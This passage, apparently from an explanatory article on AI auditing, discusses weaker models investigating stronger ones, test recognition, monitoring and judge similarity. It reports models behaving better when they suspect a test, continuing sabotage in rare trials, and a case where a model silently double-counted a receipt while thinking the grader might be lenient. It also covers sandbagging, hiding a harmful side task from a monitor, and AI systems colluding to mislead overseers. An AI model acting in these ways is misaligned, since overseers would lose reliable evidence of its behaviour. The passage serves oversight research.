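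Taylor and colleagues didn't vary the investigators' ability, so their results don't show how much a capability gap matters. The same team did fairly well in a practice round with simpler models, catching one of the two sandbaggers and accusing none of the harmless models. In the final round, the team's ability was the same but the evidence was more ambiguous, and a more capable investigator might have struggled too. The study also had only one team and ten models in all, so its percentages are too uncertain to apply elsewhere.

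### When the target recognises a test

If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, its test behaviour is misleading, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone.

Current models are good at recognising tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes results from the UK AI Security Institute. When shown a real conversation and an artificial imitation, Opus 5 identified which was which 95% of the time, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and 72% for Claude Opus 4.7. All the models could also reliably distinguish ordinary use from the institute's tests of whether they would sabotage safety research, although this was probably easier because the tests involved higher stakes than most real work.

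These results came from asking the models directly. When nobody asked, Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of one set of trials and 2.8% of another, so a model's silence is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. In the second set, Opus 5 began partway through a task in which it appeared to have already sabotaged some research. It actively continued the sabotage in only 2 of 1,482 trials. The institute doesn't take this as proof of how the model behaves in real use, because there is some evidence that models can act on a suspicion of being tested without writing it down.

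Misbehaviour that an investigator catches in a test is real even if the target recognised the test. But if the investigator finds none, the target may be well behaved or may have recognised the test, and more clean results won't show which. Internal evidence can sometimes distinguish the two, because investigators can change how the model represents its situation without changing the prompt. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's results from trying this on that earlier model. Suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had little effect on other tests.

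This is a counterfactual experiment on the model's suspicion, which an investigator can't remove by editing the prompt. A weak investigator could run it once somebody had found the right representations, but if the set were incomplete, some suspicion would remain and the model would look safer than it is.

A model's internals can also reveal thoughts that it doesn't write down. In one case, Anthropic gave Opus 5 a set of expenses to check and didn't mention grading. Opus 5 noticed that it was about to count one receipt twice and wrote in its reasoning that it would point out the overlap. At that point, a natural-language autoencoder described its activations with phrases such as "maybe the grader is lenient". Opus 5's final answer counted the receipt twice and didn't mention the overlap.

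Anthropic ran this analysis mainly on conversations that other monitoring had already flagged, and on an early version of the model. Even if the autoencoder's description is accurate, the example shows only that such thoughts occur, not how common they are.

### Who audits a new frontier model

Developers already use weaker models to investigate stronger ones. Anthropic considers Opus 5 substantially stronger than Opus 4.8 in every area it tested, and yet it gave Opus 4.8 several of the jobs in the assessment:

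| Job | Model that did it | Compared with Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator in the main behavioural audit | Opus 4.8, in a version without safeguards | Weaker |
| Investigator in the same audit | A Mythos model | Probably about equal |
| Judge of the audit's results | Mythos 5 | About equal |
| Summarising about 1.5 million episodes from training | Opus 4.8 | Weaker |
| Watching for hidden tasks in a software environment | Opus 4.6 | Weaker |
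| Reviewing a draft of the alignment assessment | Mythos 5 | About equal |

The main audit had about 3,200 sessions. In each one, an investigator set up a simulated situation for Opus 5, played the user, and could rewind the conversation to try something else. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was better aligned than any earlier Claude model. But the scores it published are averaged over all sessions, so they don't show whether Opus 4.8 found less than Mythos did. Also, unlike in an auditing game, nobody knows what problems there were to find.

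People had also done much of the hardest work in advance. They wrote most of the 1,600 scenarios and chose the several dozen qualities that the judge scored, so Opus 4.8 only had to explore situations that somebody had already thought of.

The monitoring test is more informative about capability gaps, because the target really was trying to hide something. Anthropic told Opus 5 to do a harmful task alongside its normal work without attracting attention, while the weaker Opus 4.6 read everything it did, including its reasoning. Opus 5 finished the hidden task more often than other recent Opus models did, but the monitor caught it nearly every time, so it succeeded unnoticed in fewer than 1% of attempts. This is far better than the rates in Engels and colleagues' games, perhaps partly because the monitor could read the target's reasoning. However, Mythos Preview, an earlier and very capable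 model, went unnoticed much more often.

Anthropic also looked for sandbagging in 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities. A grader model flagged 18 as at all unusual, and in 16 of those Opus 5 had found a way to raise its score by exploiting the test but decided not to use it. Anthropic saw no sandbagging that would have affected the results. But this was a black-box check, and Cedar had passed a much longer one.

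Anthropic writes in the system card that a sufficiently clever model could fool its assessments by hiding its intentions or abilities, and that it could no longer trust its current evidence from behaviour if a model became too good at acting unnoticed. Mythos 5 reviewed the draft and found it honest but pointed out two gaps, including the lack of attention to how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents. This criticism was useful, but it came from another Claude model, which may have the same blind spots as the one under investigation.

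### Investigators that make different mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

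Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If this happens on 91% of questions instead, their similarity is 0.5. The full similarity measure also accounts for how confident the models are and whether they give the same wrong answer.

The researchers then had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to hard exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the small Qwen model scored only 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama scored 51%. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because better models gave better answers, but it remained for every judge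 after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. The strongest available investigators may therefore overlook the same things as the target and each other, which is a reason not to rely on them alone. This adds to the safety and cost arguments for using weak investigators.

Being weaker isn't enough to make an investigator independent, though. Opus 4.8 is weaker than Opus 5 but comes from the same developer and probably had much of the same training. Smaller judges were also less accurate than larger ones and more strongly influenced by similarity. An investigator from a different developer is more likely to be independent. In 2025, Anthropic used its auditing agent on OpenAI's models as well as its own and found concerning behaviour in simulated tests of all of them, though nothing it considered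 extreme.

A weaker investigator can be worth adding to a stronger one even if it would be a poor replacement for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong investigator misses 20% of problems. Adding a much weaker one that misses half of all problems, independently of the first, would reduce the share missed to 10%, whereas adding one that misses the same problems as the first would leave it at 20%. The weaker investigator would also raise false alarms that somebody would have to check.

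Engels and colleagues mention that advanced models might also cooperate to mislead their overseer, which is another reason not to give every job to close relatives of the target. But the comparison of explainers for Llama 3.1 8B showed that close relatives are also the best at reading the target's activations, so an investigator chosen for its independence may have to rely on a relative for that task.
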